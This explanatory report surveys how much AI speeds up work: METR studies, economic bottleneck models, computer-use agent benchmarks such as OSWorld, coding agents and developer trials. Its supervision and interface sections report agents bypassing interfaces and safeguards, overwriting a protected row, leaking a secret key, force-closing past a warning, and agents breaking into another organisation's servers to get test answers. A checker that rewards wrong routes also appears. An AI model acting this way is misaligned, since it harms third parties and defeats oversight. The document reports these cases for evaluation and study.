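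The METR analysis of coding agents covered 5,305 transcripts from seven of its technical staff in January 2026. It compared how long the staff spent on their work to a language model's estimate of how long the same work would take without AI, and found time savings of about 1.5 to 13 times. METR treats these figures as a soft upper limit on the true gain, because people had chosen tasks on which they expected the agent to help and the transcripts left out the rest of their day. In a small sample of eight code changes, about 47% of the estimated time without AI was for what METR's staff call "Cadillac tasks", which they take on only because AI has made them easy.

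METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, who reported a median speed-up of three times but a gain in value of only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. These figures are impressions, and people have overestimated such effects before. METR examined the seven respondents who gave at least two estimates of a tenfold or greater gain in value. It could inspect public results of the work for two of them, and it was confident that both had overstated the gain.

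The choice of tasks can also make AI look less useful than it is. In a developer trial by METR (2026), 30% to 50% of participants held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI.

Saving time increases output only if workers use that time for more work. The Decoder describes a six-month study in which active users of an AI tool spent about two hours less a week on email. The researchers found no clear sign that the time went into other tasks, although the users did less work after hours. That benefits the workers but would not increase their employer's output.

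### From one worker to an organisation

Organisations add waiting time that isn't part of anyone's job. Suppose a planning application takes 20 days of desk work and then 40 days with the council. If the desk work becomes ten times faster, the total falls from 60 days to 42, which is only about 1.4 times faster. The firm could prepare many more applications in the same hours, but if every firm did so, the council's queue would grow. Experiments and physical work cause similar delays. Even if an AI system designed a perfect drug in seconds, the clinical trials would still take years.

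Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, examines how faster coding affects research at an AI company. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI does not help with the other half. If research always needed code and other work in fixed proportions, its output could at most double, as Amdahl's law implies, and researchers would have no use for eight times as much code.

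In economics, the elasticity of substitution measures how well more of one thing makes up for a shortage of another. When it is zero, extra units of one are useless without more of the other, like left shoes without right shoes. When it is one, multiplying the amount of code by M multiplies a researcher's output by M to the power of coding's share of the time. In Kwa's case this is the square root of eight, or about 2.8. Kwa's central estimate is lower, around 2.5, because AI probably speeds up unimportant code the most. If AI also writes much longer code for the same purpose, the figure could be about two.

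A company's research also needs computing power for experiments. Kwa borrows a rule of thumb in which the pace of research is researchers' output to the power of 0.55, multiplied by computing power to the power of 0.45. If computing power stays the same, researchers who are 2.8 times more productive make the company's research only about 1.8 times faster, and a tenfold speed-up would need researchers about 66 times more productive. The exponents are uncertain, and others at METR disagree with Kwa, but the example shows that an eightfold rise in code can produce a much smaller rise in research.

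### Weak links in the economy

The economist Charles Jones and colleagues apply the same reasoning to whole economies. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, treat tasks as complements, which means that plenty of one cannot fully replace another. With σ for the elasticity and Y₁, Y₂ and so on for the amount of each task done, total output in the simplest version of their model is

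Y = (Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ−1)), with σ below 1

If every task but one becomes unlimited, total output equals the output of the remaining task, the weak link. With ten equal tasks and an elasticity of 0.5, making nine of them unlimited raises total output exactly tenfold, which is also the ceiling that Amdahl's law gives for p = 0.9.

Jones and Tonetti also calculated that if machines had improved as they did but been given no new tasks after 1950, 87% of US private-sector productivity growth up to 2023 would have disappeared. The figure relies on automation dates they got by querying ChatGPT, a step they call "heroic".

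In their simulations, AI that continues the historical pattern raises economic growth to only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy instead automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but not until around 2060. Jones (2026) concludes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth accelerates only after automation has removed the vast majority of weak links.

The opposing argument is that a general system could remove many of these links at once. Epoch AI modelled an economy in which AI does all remote work and half of the displaced workers move into other jobs. The AI supplies the equivalent of 100 to 1,000 times as many remote workers. With an elasticity of 0.5, which Epoch AI treats as a pessimistic lower limit, US output roughly doubles. Unlimited remote work alone would multiply output by about 1.5, and the workers who change jobs supply most of the rest. With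 an elasticity of ten, output grows more than tenfold.

Epoch AI finds the higher figure more plausible, mainly because of evidence from the pandemic. About a third of US workers switched to remote work in 2020, yet output fell by only about 9%, and part of that fall occurred because millions of people stopped working. Published estimates for skilled and unskilled labour, a rough stand-in for remote and other work, also mostly lie between one and three.

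The pandemic is weak evidence for an elasticity of ten. It showed that many people could do much the same job from home, but not that 100 times as many analysts could replace nurses, builders or warehouse staff. The need for those workers would become more pressing as analysis became abundant. The doubling is easier to defend because it already assumes that remote and other work are poor substitutes for each other.

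Critics of the slow forecasts question how long the weak links would last. Bayesian Investor (2026) expects more general AI to automate the remaining tasks sooner, raising annual growth to at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation spreads fast enough. Jones and Tonetti's simulations also allow for this, so the disagreement is largely about how fast AI takes over new kinds of task.

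Restrepo (2025) considers the limiting case, in which AGI can do all economically valuable work. As computing power expands, the economy automates every task that growth depends on, and output then grows in line with computing power. A near-AGI system would not fit this case if even one of those tasks still needed people.

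## Operating a computer from instructions in plain language

Gato could control a robot arm but had not been trained to fill in forms. To take over office work, a model has to operate the software people already use, much of which other programs can't easily control. A computer-use agent avoids this problem by using the same screen, mouse and keyboard as a person. The user only has to type an instruction such as "submit my travel expenses".

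### How the loop works

*Computer use is far from solved* (2026), an essay by Steelman Labs, a company that develops computer-use models, describes the loop that computer-using agents run. A program takes a screenshot, a language model reasons about it and outputs an action, the program carries out the action, and the cycle repeats. *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) presents a minimal agent that does this in fewer than 20 lines of code. On each pass, the model receives the instruction, the latest screenshot and a record of earlier screenshots and actions. It returns a list of actions, such as a click 640 pixels from the left and 400 from the top, followed by typing "hello". The run ends when the model returns no list, or after 500 passes.

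In one task from *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a paper by XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong and its collaborators, an agent has to file a reimbursement claim. It has to read the expense policy for the right account codes, find receipts in an email inbox, match them with charges on a bank's website, and copy the employee's details from an earlier claim before it fills in and submits the form. It sees only one screen at a time, so it has to keep the amounts and codes in its record of the task as it moves between applications.

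After the last click, the screen shows that the claim was submitted, but not whether the figures are right. The model can reopen the claim and compare it with the receipts, but doing so takes more passes through the loop, which doesn't require this check.

### Training on demonstrations and rewards

In February 2022, three months before Gato, Peter Humphreys and colleagues at DeepMind published *A data-driven approach for learning to control computers*. Their network used a mouse and keyboard to operate small web pages, following written instructions. They collected about 2.4 million demonstrations from 77 people on 104 short tasks, such as completing a form, and trained the network by having it imitate these and by reinforcement learning. Random clicking almost never completes a form, so without the demonstrations the network would rarely receive a reward to learn from.

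The network matched the average human score across the whole set of tasks, and the researchers found strong evidence of transfer between them. That is a better transfer result than Gato's, although small web pages are much more alike than Atari games and photo captions are.

Developers still combine the two methods, but they now start from a large language model that can read a page and already has some knowledge of spreadsheets. They train it on recorded sessions, then let it practise on virtual machines, which are simulated computers they can reset after each attempt. A program checks the outcome, perhaps by testing whether the right total is in the right cell, and rewards success.

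Such checks are hard to write. XLANG Lab gives the example of a task to find the shortest walking route. A program that checked only the points along the way would also accept a driving route, and a model trained against it could learn that either is acceptable.

### Ways around the screen

Many agents can also work without the screen. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) describes one that clicks and types but can also run commands on the same machine to inspect files or process long documents. In XLANG Lab's analysis, code, files and direct calls to other programs made up 78% of the activity of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, they made up about 37%, the same share as work on the screen.

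An essay by Steelman Labs describes a test in which GPT-5.5 booked a hotel suite by reading the website's source code, finding the internal address that receives bookings, and sending the reservation there. The essay argues that agents do this because they are bad at using interfaces, and that they bypassed most of the test's tasks instead of solving them as intended. XLANG Lab's own count was lower, with agents bypassing the visible interface in about a third of the tasks, across 216 attempts.

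An employer may want an agent to use commands instead of clicking through the interface, since one command that changes 500 rows is faster than 500 clicks and easier to repeat. But software often puts its warnings and safeguards in the interface, and an agent that bypasses it can miss them. In a purchase-order task, GPT-5.5 edited the code underlying a spreadsheet file and overwrote a protected row instead of adding the approved purchases.

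### From ACT-1 to commercial agents

Adept, the start-up whose plan looked better to one forum commenter after Gato, announced its first large model on 14 September 2022. *ACT-1* (2022) describes a transformer that clicked, typed and scrolled in the Chrome browser in response to typed requests. One sentence could replace ten or more clicks in Salesforce, a program for managing sales. Adept had sped up its demonstration videos, but expected the delays in future systems to be mostly unnoticeable.

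In the announcement, Adept equated general intelligence with the ability to do everything that people do at a computer. By that definition, a system that did a large share of computer-based work would almost automatically be close to AGI. The definition leaves out physical skill but is still demanding, because people prove theorems and run companies using computers.

Adept did not stay independent long enough to test the idea at scale. In June 2024, Amazon hired Adept's chief executive, David Luan, along with other founders and part of the team, and licensed Adept's technology. Luan's new group at Amazon released a browser agent, Nova Act, in March 2025.

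Anthropic gave developers a test version of computer use with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024. OpenAI released Operator, an agent with its own web browser, in January 2025. Operator handed control back to the user for passwords and payment details, and asked the user to confirm steps such as placing an order.

### Scores on short tasks

XLANG Lab released OSWorld, the best-known test of computer use, in April 2024. It has 369 tasks in real desktop software. One is to tidy a column of film titles in a spreadsheet. A typical task takes people about two minutes. According to systems-analysis.ru, human participants completed 72.36% of the tasks and the best model completed 12.24%. The participants were computer science students who had not seen the tasks before and did not know all the software, so an expert would probably score higher.

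XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) presents a revised version of OSWorld, released in July 2025, with corrected tasks and more reliable checks. The human score comes from the original version. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* reproduces the official results for the revised version, and LLM Stats' *OSWorld Screenshot-only* gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on the original.

| Date | System | Score | Source |
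|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Best model at launch | 12.2% | systems-analysis.ru |
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using screenshots alone | 14.9% | LLM Stats |
| July 2025 | OpenAI's early computer-use model | 31.3% | Yutori |
| October 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.9% | Yutori |
| December 2025 | Agent S3, choosing among ten attempts | 72.6% | Yutori |
| April 2026 | Holo3 | 80.4% | Yutori |
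| July 2026 | Intelligence-Indeed Agent, which also writes code | 90.2% | Yutori |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% | Yutori |

The December 2025 result was the first above the human score, but it took ten attempts at each task. In February 2026, an agent from Lenovo passed the human score with one attempt at each task. Holo3, a specialised model with only 35 billion parameters, came close to the largest general models on short tasks.

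### Longer workflows

XLANG Lab released OSWorld 2.0 in June 2026. It has 108 tasks, and the median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. The tasks use desktop software and copies of services such as email, banking and team chat. Some tasks change while the agent is working, and a simulated user can answer questions.

Tasks have about 27 checkpoints on average. The partial score gives credit for each checkpoint, while the strict score counts a task only if everything is right. At launch, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, had a partial score of 54.8% and a strict score of 20.6%. Strict scores also fell steeply as tasks got longer. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, but none that take longer than 163 minutes.

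Scores have risen quickly since then, but the published figures are hard to compare. Steel.dev, which tracks who ran each test and how, warns that an August revision changed both the tasks and the grading, and that several companies report scores only for tasks that need no internet access. The highest strict score in the table below comes from *OSWorld 2.0*, a page by Snorkel AI, which helped develop the test.

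| System | Strict | Partial | Conditions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | XLANG Lab's run at launch | *OSWorld 2.0* |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.3% | 62.7% | Snorkel AI's run | Snorkel AI |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31.4% | 68.3% | Snorkel AI's run | Snorkel AI |
| Claude Opus 5 | 44.3% | 77.7% | Second listed result at the same effort setting | Snorkel AI |
| Simular Sai | 28.3% | 73.0% | Company's run | Steel.dev |
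| GPT-6 Astra | Not given | 72.6% | Company's run, offline tasks only | Steel.dev |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Company's run, modified tasks and grading | Steel.dev |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Not given | 69.2% | Company's run, offline tasks only | Steel.dev |

Snorkel AI does not explain why its two strict scores for Claude Opus 5 differ by 13 points, but the August revision is a likely reason. Using either figure, the best strict score rose by at least half in a few months.

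If 44.3% of tasks in the higher Opus 5 result earned full credit and the overall average was 77.7%, the other tasks averaged about 60%. A claim that is 60% right may be useful to somebody who can finish it, but not to somebody who has to find the errors first. A high partial score also doesn't guarantee many finished tasks, as Simular Sai's results show.

The newest models have been scored on a different test, Agents' Last Exam. It contains more than 1,000 professional tasks from 55 fields, according to *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), and agents may use written commands as well as the screen. On version 1.1, Snorkel AI lists GPT-6.2 Astra at 47.5%, Claude Fable 5.2 at 46.9% and Qwen 4 at 46.7%. Only about a third of the test's public tasks rely mainly on graphical software, so it measures professional work at a computer more than the ability to use a graphical interface.

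### How long an agent takes

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and promoted its ability to use a computer (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model took about 40 minutes per OSWorld 2.0 task, with a partial score of 72.6%. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, took about 75 minutes and scored 65.7%. The human median is 96 minutes, so GPT-6 Astra is about 2.4 times as fast as a person.

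This ratio is rough for several reasons. The human median covers all 108 tasks, but OpenAI used only those that work offline. OpenAI's times come from simulations of the system's delays. And the person finishes the task in 96 minutes, whereas many of the agent's 40-minute attempts leave something undone or wrong.

Aggarwal and colleagues measured actual running times on 52 of the tasks and found that GPT-6 Astra was much faster. The table compares both their averages and OpenAI's figures with the same human median.

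| Agent and effort setting | Partial score | Average time | Ratio to human median | Model cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, high | 75.0% | 15 min | 6.3 | $7.39 |
| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 76.9% | 21 min | 4.7 | $8.18 |
| Claude Opus 5, low | 52.1% | 23 min | 4.2 | $10.01 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, medium | 59.9% | 34 min | 2.8 | $2.92 |
| Kimi K3, maximum | 28.5% | 80 min | 1.2 | $5.63 |
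| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI's figures) | 72.6% | 40 min | 2.4 | Not given |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI's figures) | 65.7% | 75 min | 1.3 | Not given |

Differences in the tasks chosen, the effort setting and the timing method could all contribute to the gap between 15 and 40 minutes. The measured times are better evidence of what a user would experience, but they include failed attempts, and the comparison is between an average over some tasks and a median over all of them. Even the best ratio is below ten, before adding the time a person spends on instructions and review.

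The speed advantage nearly disappears on short tasks. GPT-6 Astra averaged 90 seconds on 50 tasks from the original OSWorld, against a published human median of 112 seconds on the full set. It also got more tasks right than people did, scoring 91%.

The model's computing takes up most of those 90 seconds, and the computer's response only about 14. The usual set-up waits two seconds after each action to let the software react. When Aggarwal and colleagues cut this delay to milliseconds, the average time rose to 99 seconds. Screenshots were now taken before menus and dialog boxes had opened, so the agent had to take another. In one case it opened a "Save As" box, received a screenshot that didn't show the box, and 5.8 seconds later requested a new one.

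Making fewer passes through the loop saves more time. At the extra-high setting, GPT-6 Astra took 127 seconds per short task when it could send several actions at once, and 183 seconds when it could send only one at a time. All five of its attempts at the film-title task were correct, but their speed varied. One attempt entered formulas for successive rows and took 97 seconds, while another filled the whole column with a single formula and took 40 seconds.

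More reasoning can save time for the same reason. Gemini 3 Flash Preview averaged 492 seconds at its low effort setting and 268 at medium, because at low effort it kept repeating actions that did not work. Its score was also higher at medium effort, at 58% compared with 34%. Better planning could therefore increase speed further, even without faster chips.

### Where agents go wrong

The most detailed evidence about how agents fail comes from XLANG Lab's study of models available in June 2026. The agents could usually click, type and write code. They scored lowest on tasks that depended on information that was missing from the instruction, scattered across many items, contradictory or changing.

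In the reimbursement task, the employee's details are in an earlier claim, but the agent isn't told to look there. The researchers call this implicit state. A new employee might ask a colleague for help, but in a visa application with missing financial evidence, weaker agents submitted an incomplete form even though they could have asked the simulated user for the documents.

In the purchase-order task, sources conflict and requirements change during the work. While the agent is reading one request, a chat message overrides an earlier rule, and a later message changes the budget and the choice of suppliers. Agents often treated these messages as background and continued with the old plan. Claude Opus 4.7 kept the spreadsheet intact but missed an approval recorded in another program.

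Agents also struggle with precise clicking. On one hotel-booking page, an advertisement moves continuously across the screen. The agent finds the ad's close button in a screenshot, but the button has moved by the time the agent clicks. People close such a window easily. Partly for this reason, agents often had difficulty with tasks that people finished in under half an hour. On 44% of these tasks, the agents' average partial score was below 30%.

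Agents seldom corrected their mistakes. Every model in the study spent less than 7% of its activity recovering from errors and repairing them. In the reimbursement task, one agent read the rules and checked the bank charges but still submitted a claim with wrong or missing details.

*OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines where in a task agents fail. Its 305 tasks are divided into 2,814 smaller goals, most of which depend on earlier ones. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, reached every achievable goal in 77.7% of tasks. Another language model judged whether each goal was complete, and it agreed with human judgments about 94% of the time.

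All 14 models in the study were worse at dragging and moving the pointer than at clicking. For Claude Opus 4.8, 92.5% of clicks made progress towards a goal, compared with 74.3% of drags. Both are improving quickly. In the preceding version, 41% of drags made progress. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra found the right item on screen 92.7% of the time in a test with professional software, up from 76.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

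Wang and colleagues also changed the operating system's appearance and version. Qwen 3.8 Flash Next completed 67% of tasks with rarely tested applications on a familiar desktop but only 33% on unfamiliar desktops, while GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on both. The comparison is imperfect because the tasks differed as well as the desktops, but it suggests that the stronger model had learned something more general than the layout of one system. An office that changes its accounting software would need a model that can transfer what it has learned in this way.

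### "Largely solved" or "far from solved"?

In June 2026, XLANG Lab argued that OSWorld scores overstated agents' real progress because the tasks were short, though it acknowledged that Claude Opus 4.8's score of 83.5% suggested that desktop computer use was "largely solved". In September, Aggarwal and colleagues wrote that agents had recently surpassed people on many standard tests, including difficult long ones. In their study, GPT-6 Astra reached partial scores above 90% on two further tests, one of long tasks and one of tasks with a user's personal files and accounts.

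Steelman Labs took the opposite view in July 2026. It cited the 20.6% strict score on OSWorld 2.0 and a best result of 26.2% on Agents' Last Exam, and found that doing the work oneself was easier than using an agent. It called larger models and more computing a "dead end", arguing that the loop of screenshots and actions is too slow for interfaces that move. The company has an interest in this conclusion because it is developing an alternative in which a separate, faster model controls the mouse.

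Both scores the essay cited were out of date within months. The best strict score on OSWorld 2.0 has roughly doubled, and the leading result on the newer version of Agents' Last Exam is 47.5%. Developers achieved these results mostly with the kind of loop the essay rejected. Its point about reaction time may still be right for games, video calls and moving advertisements, but most office software waits for the user.

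As of December 2026, agents seem able to operate most ordinary software but not yet reliable enough to finish a long piece of work correctly. Some professional work is much harder for them than average scores indicate. On MBABench 2.0, where agents build financial models in spreadsheets, the best result Snorkel AI lists is 15.8%.

### Why supervision still takes time

An agent can finish a task and still do damage. In XLANG Lab's tests, one agent uploaded a software project as instructed but left a secret access key in the files. Another noticed that the disk had 398 megabytes free and downloaded 372 megabytes of audio anyway, which filled it. When a document-recovery warning stopped an agent, the agent force-closed the program several times and carried on. A check of the final document would not reveal any of these problems.

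Agents have also caused trouble outside their test environments. Wang and colleagues cite a recent security incident at OpenAI, in which agents broke into another organisation's servers to get the answers to a test. Grading only their answers would have rewarded the break-in.

Newer models appear to be safer. On OpenAI's internal test of computer-use tasks chosen to provoke misbehaviour, GPT-6 Astra had a failure rate of 2.4%, compared with 22.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An automatic reviewer reduced Astra's rate to 1.8%. Ordinary tasks should go wrong less often than the test tasks, but an office that delegates hundreds of tasks a day would still need somebody to approve payments, messages to customers and deletions.

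The time supervision takes depends on how much the person has to see. Annotators for OSWorld-Pro took five to 20 hours to label every step of a single task, far longer than the task itself would take. No employer would ask for that much detail, but the time it took shows why people review the results and a few risky steps instead of watching the whole run.

The delegation formula gives a rough estimate of the human time that remains. For a 96-minute task with five minutes of instruction, ten minutes of review and the best listed strict score of 44.3%, a person who redoes every failed task from scratch spends an average of 68 minutes, a speed-up of 1.4. If repairing a failed attempt takes a quarter of the original time, the average falls to 28 minutes and the speed-up rises to 3.4. The second case is more realistic when most of the work is right and the errors are easy to find. Even if the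 agent never failed, the 15 minutes of instruction and review would limit the speed-up to 6.4.

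## Coding assistance and the measured speed of software work

Computer-use agents often write a short program instead of clicking through menus. Programming is also the computer work in which researchers have measured AI's effect on speed most carefully. Their results range from a slowdown of about a fifth to self-reported tenfold speedups on single tasks. The models improved a great deal between the earliest and latest results, but the researchers also measured different things.

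### From code completion to coding agents

GitHub, a Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and share code, released a preview of Copilot in June 2021. Copilot ran on OpenAI's Codex model. When a programmer typed a comment or the start of a function, Copilot suggested the next few lines, which the programmer could accept or ignore. Copilot did not run the code, so the programmer had to catch any mistakes.

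From late 2022, chatbots such as ChatGPT could write a whole function or explain an error message, but people still copied text between the chat window and their code. A coding agent opens and edits the files itself, runs commands, and receives the output of each command as text.

Suppose a shop's billing program refunds the sales tax twice when a customer returns something. The agent searches the code for "refund" and reads the files it finds. It writes a small test that refunds an item bought for £100 plus £20 tax and checks that the refund is £120. The program pays out £140, so the test fails. The agent finds two functions that both add the tax, removes one of the additions and runs the test again. It passes, but an older test for partial refunds now fails, so the agent has to find a change that passes both tests. When all the tests pass, it submits a pull request, a proposed change that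 the program's maintainers can inspect and merge.

The start-up Cognition announced Devin, an agent of this kind, in March 2024. Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025, and OpenAI reused the name Codex for its own agent that May. The programmer Willison (2026) puts the turning point in late 2025, with GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Willison considers these models incremental improvements that happened to bring many much harder programming problems within reach.

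### Why code is easier to automate than other work

A computer can check much of what a program does by running it. In 2021, *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, by Chen, Tworek and colleagues, tested the original Codex on 164 short programming problems with automatic tests. Codex solved 28.8% of them in one attempt. With 100 attempts at each problem, it found at least one correct answer for 70.2%. The tests could pick out that answer in seconds, whereas a person choosing among 100 versions of a legal memo would have to read them all.

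The same tests can supply the reward in reinforcement learning, which has probably shaped where AI has improved. Epoch AI looked for signs that progress had sped up and found them on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics. It warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are harder to check.

Code has other advantages. The internet holds an enormous amount of it, often with a record of who changed what and why. Mistakes are also easy to undo while the agent is working, because version-control software saves earlier versions of a project and can restore them at once. An agent that pays the wrong supplier can't undo the payment in the same way.

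However, tests cover only what somebody thought to test. METR (2025) had an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt real bug reports and feature requests from open-source projects. The agent passed the maintainers' tests on 38% of them, give or take 19 percentage points. METR reviewed some of its changes by hand and found none that a maintainer could have merged as it stood. Maintainers also want documentation, new tests and readable code, which passing the existing tests doesn't guarantee.

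### Scripts for people who do not program

Coding agents are also useful to people who don't program. An accounts assistant might have 400 supplier invoices as PDF files and need the date, amount and tax from each in a spreadsheet. Copying these by hand at three minutes per invoice would take 20 hours. A coding agent can write a script that extracts the data from all 400 in a minute or two.

If the assistant spends 15 minutes explaining the job and 75 minutes checking a sample and the odd-looking cases, the work takes an hour and a half and goes about 13 times faster. If the assistant instead compares every row with its invoice, at two minutes each, the work takes more than 13 hours and goes only 1.5 times faster. The script does the same thing in both cases, so the tenfold gain depends on whether checking a sample is enough.

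A second automatic check can sometimes replace most of the reading. The assistant could add up the extracted amounts and compare the sum with the ledger total, which would catch most wrong amounts but no wrong dates. Next month the assistant can run the script again with almost no work if the suppliers haven't changed their invoice format.

Many jobs include some work of this kind, such as renaming files, merging mailing lists or turning survey answers into charts. The method needs data that a program can access and a rule for judging whether the result is correct. It does little to help an assistant persuade a client to pay an overdue bill.

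### How long a task can agents complete?

METR's main measure of ability is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. For each task, METR estimates how long a human expert needs. It then has a model attempt the tasks and fits a logistic curve to the results, which in its simplest form is

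P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the expert's time, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that chance is one half. The horizon measures a task's size by the time an expert needs, and the agent may finish the task much faster.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports time horizons of up to 27 hours for the best public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, up from about an hour in March 2025. It estimates that horizons now double about every 3.6 months, compared with around seven months in METR's original data for 2019 to 2025. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models now usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

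Redwood Research's estimate of a month to several years is much longer because it covers only large programming projects that need few new ideas and let the agent easily test its progress.

The figures for how long tasks take people are a weak point in METR's method. When it revised its tasks in January, METR (2026) had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with this uncertainty included in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons themselves were less certain. If the people METR timed were consistently faster or slower than typical experts, by as much as individuals differ from one another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3. A horizon of 27 hours could then be anywhere from about 12 to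 62 hours.

METR's original method also averaged completion times only from people's successful attempts. Including the failed attempts raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%, since a task that many experts fail is harder than those times indicate.

A long horizon does not guarantee a large speed-up, because models fail half the time on tasks of that length. If a person then does the failed tasks from scratch, delegation cannot make the work more than twice as fast, however quickly the agent runs. A tenfold speed-up requires a success rate above 90%, and the curve can be used to estimate roughly how short tasks must be to reach it. In METR's 2025 measurements, models typically succeeded 80% of the time on tasks about a fifth as long as their horizon, which corresponds to a β of about 0.86. With that slope, a model with a 27-hour horizon would succeed 90% of the time on two-hour tasks and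 95% of the time on tasks of about 53 minutes.

Even the 53-minute task would leave a person under three minutes to instruct the agent and review its work, after allowing for the failures. The slope may differ on METR's newer tasks, but on this calculation a tenfold gain from delegation seems to depend heavily on quick repairs. An agent that fails a 27-hour task by leaving one bug has still saved most of the work if somebody can find the bug quickly.

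METR also gave models work that is hard to score. It asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. But Kinniment and colleagues found improvement on tasks of this sort, so the gap may be temporary.

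### Would a maintainer accept the change?

Cognition created FrontierCode because code can pass tests without being acceptable. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) argues that models have shown they can write correct code, and that the open question is whether they write good code. Its criterion is whether the project's maintainer would merge the change.

In each task, an agent works alone to resolve one issue in a copy of a real open-source project. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, hidden tests check that the change works, and criteria written by a maintainer cover whether it breaks anything else, builds cleanly and follows the project's conventions. An agent that fixed the refund bug by adding a third function to cancel the extra tax might pass the tests, but most maintainers would send the change back.

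Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0 on 27 October 2026. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on it, the best result in the comparison Anthropic published in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. METR's reviewers had found nothing they could merge just over a year earlier. The improvement is clear, but its size is uncertain because the two tests use different issues.

A team that uses such an agent on hard issues still has to review every change and repair or redo many of them. A repair such as renaming a variable takes a minute, but others require the reviewer to understand the whole problem, which may be most of the work.

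### Trials with working programmers

*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known early trial of Copilot. The researchers recruited 95 professional programmers through a freelancing site and gave a randomly chosen group access to Copilot. Everyone had to write a simple web server in JavaScript. Programmers with Copilot took 71 minutes on average, and the others took 161.

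That is a speed-up of 2.3, but the task was ideal for Copilot because it was small and self-contained, started from an empty file, and closely resembled many programs already on the internet. Some of the researchers worked for GitHub or its owner, Microsoft.

Gains over a whole job were smaller. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, by Cui, Demirer and colleagues, combined three experiments with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third company. Developers with access to an AI assistant completed 26% more tasks, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6% to 46%. The measure is per developer, so it also reflects the parts of the job the assistant could not help with.

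*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, by Becker, Rush and colleagues, describes METR's 2025 trial. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 real tasks in large open-source projects to which they had contributed for five years on average. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. When they could use AI, most developers used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and the Claude models of the time.

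The tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and after the trial they still believed it had saved them 20%.

Screen recordings show where some of the time went. The developers spent less time writing code and searching for information, but more time writing prompts, waiting for the AI and reviewing its output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. They also knew their projects so well that they could often make a change faster than they could explain it.

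METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. The table shows each trial's change in working time as a speed-up, where a figure below one means AI slowed people down.

| Trial | Participants | Change in time with AI (95% interval) | Speed-up (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues, 2023 | 95 freelancers | −56% (−89% to −21%) | 2.3 (1.3 to 9.1) |
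| METR, early 2025 | 16 experienced developers | +19% (+2% to +39%) | 0.84 (0.72 to 0.98) |
| METR, from August 2025 | 10 returning developers | −18% (−38% to +9%) | 1.2 (0.92 to 1.6) |
| METR, from August 2025 | 47 new developers | −4% (−15% to +9%) | 1.04 (0.92 to 1.2) |

METR does not trust the follow-up's figures and thinks they are probably too low. Many developers were no longer willing to work without AI, even for pay. One compared working without it to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made the offer easier to refuse. Some participants held back tasks, and one completed none of the tasks METR had assigned to be done without AI.

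Some developers also found it hard to say how long a task had taken, because they had started an agent on it and worked on something else until it finished.

A trial can greatly understate the speed-up from AI if developers withhold the tasks it helps with most. One developer admitted to avoiding issues that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. Suppose a developer has one task like that and nine others that each take two hours without AI and 4% less with it. All ten would take 38 hours without AI and about 19 with it, which is nearly twice as fast. If the developer leaves out the 20-hour task, the measured speed-up would be 1.04 times.

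The first trial may have had a milder form of the same problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant recalls submitting neat, well-defined tasks and holding back important or daunting ones to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. The participant found a slowdown believable with the models of early 2025, but much less so only months later.

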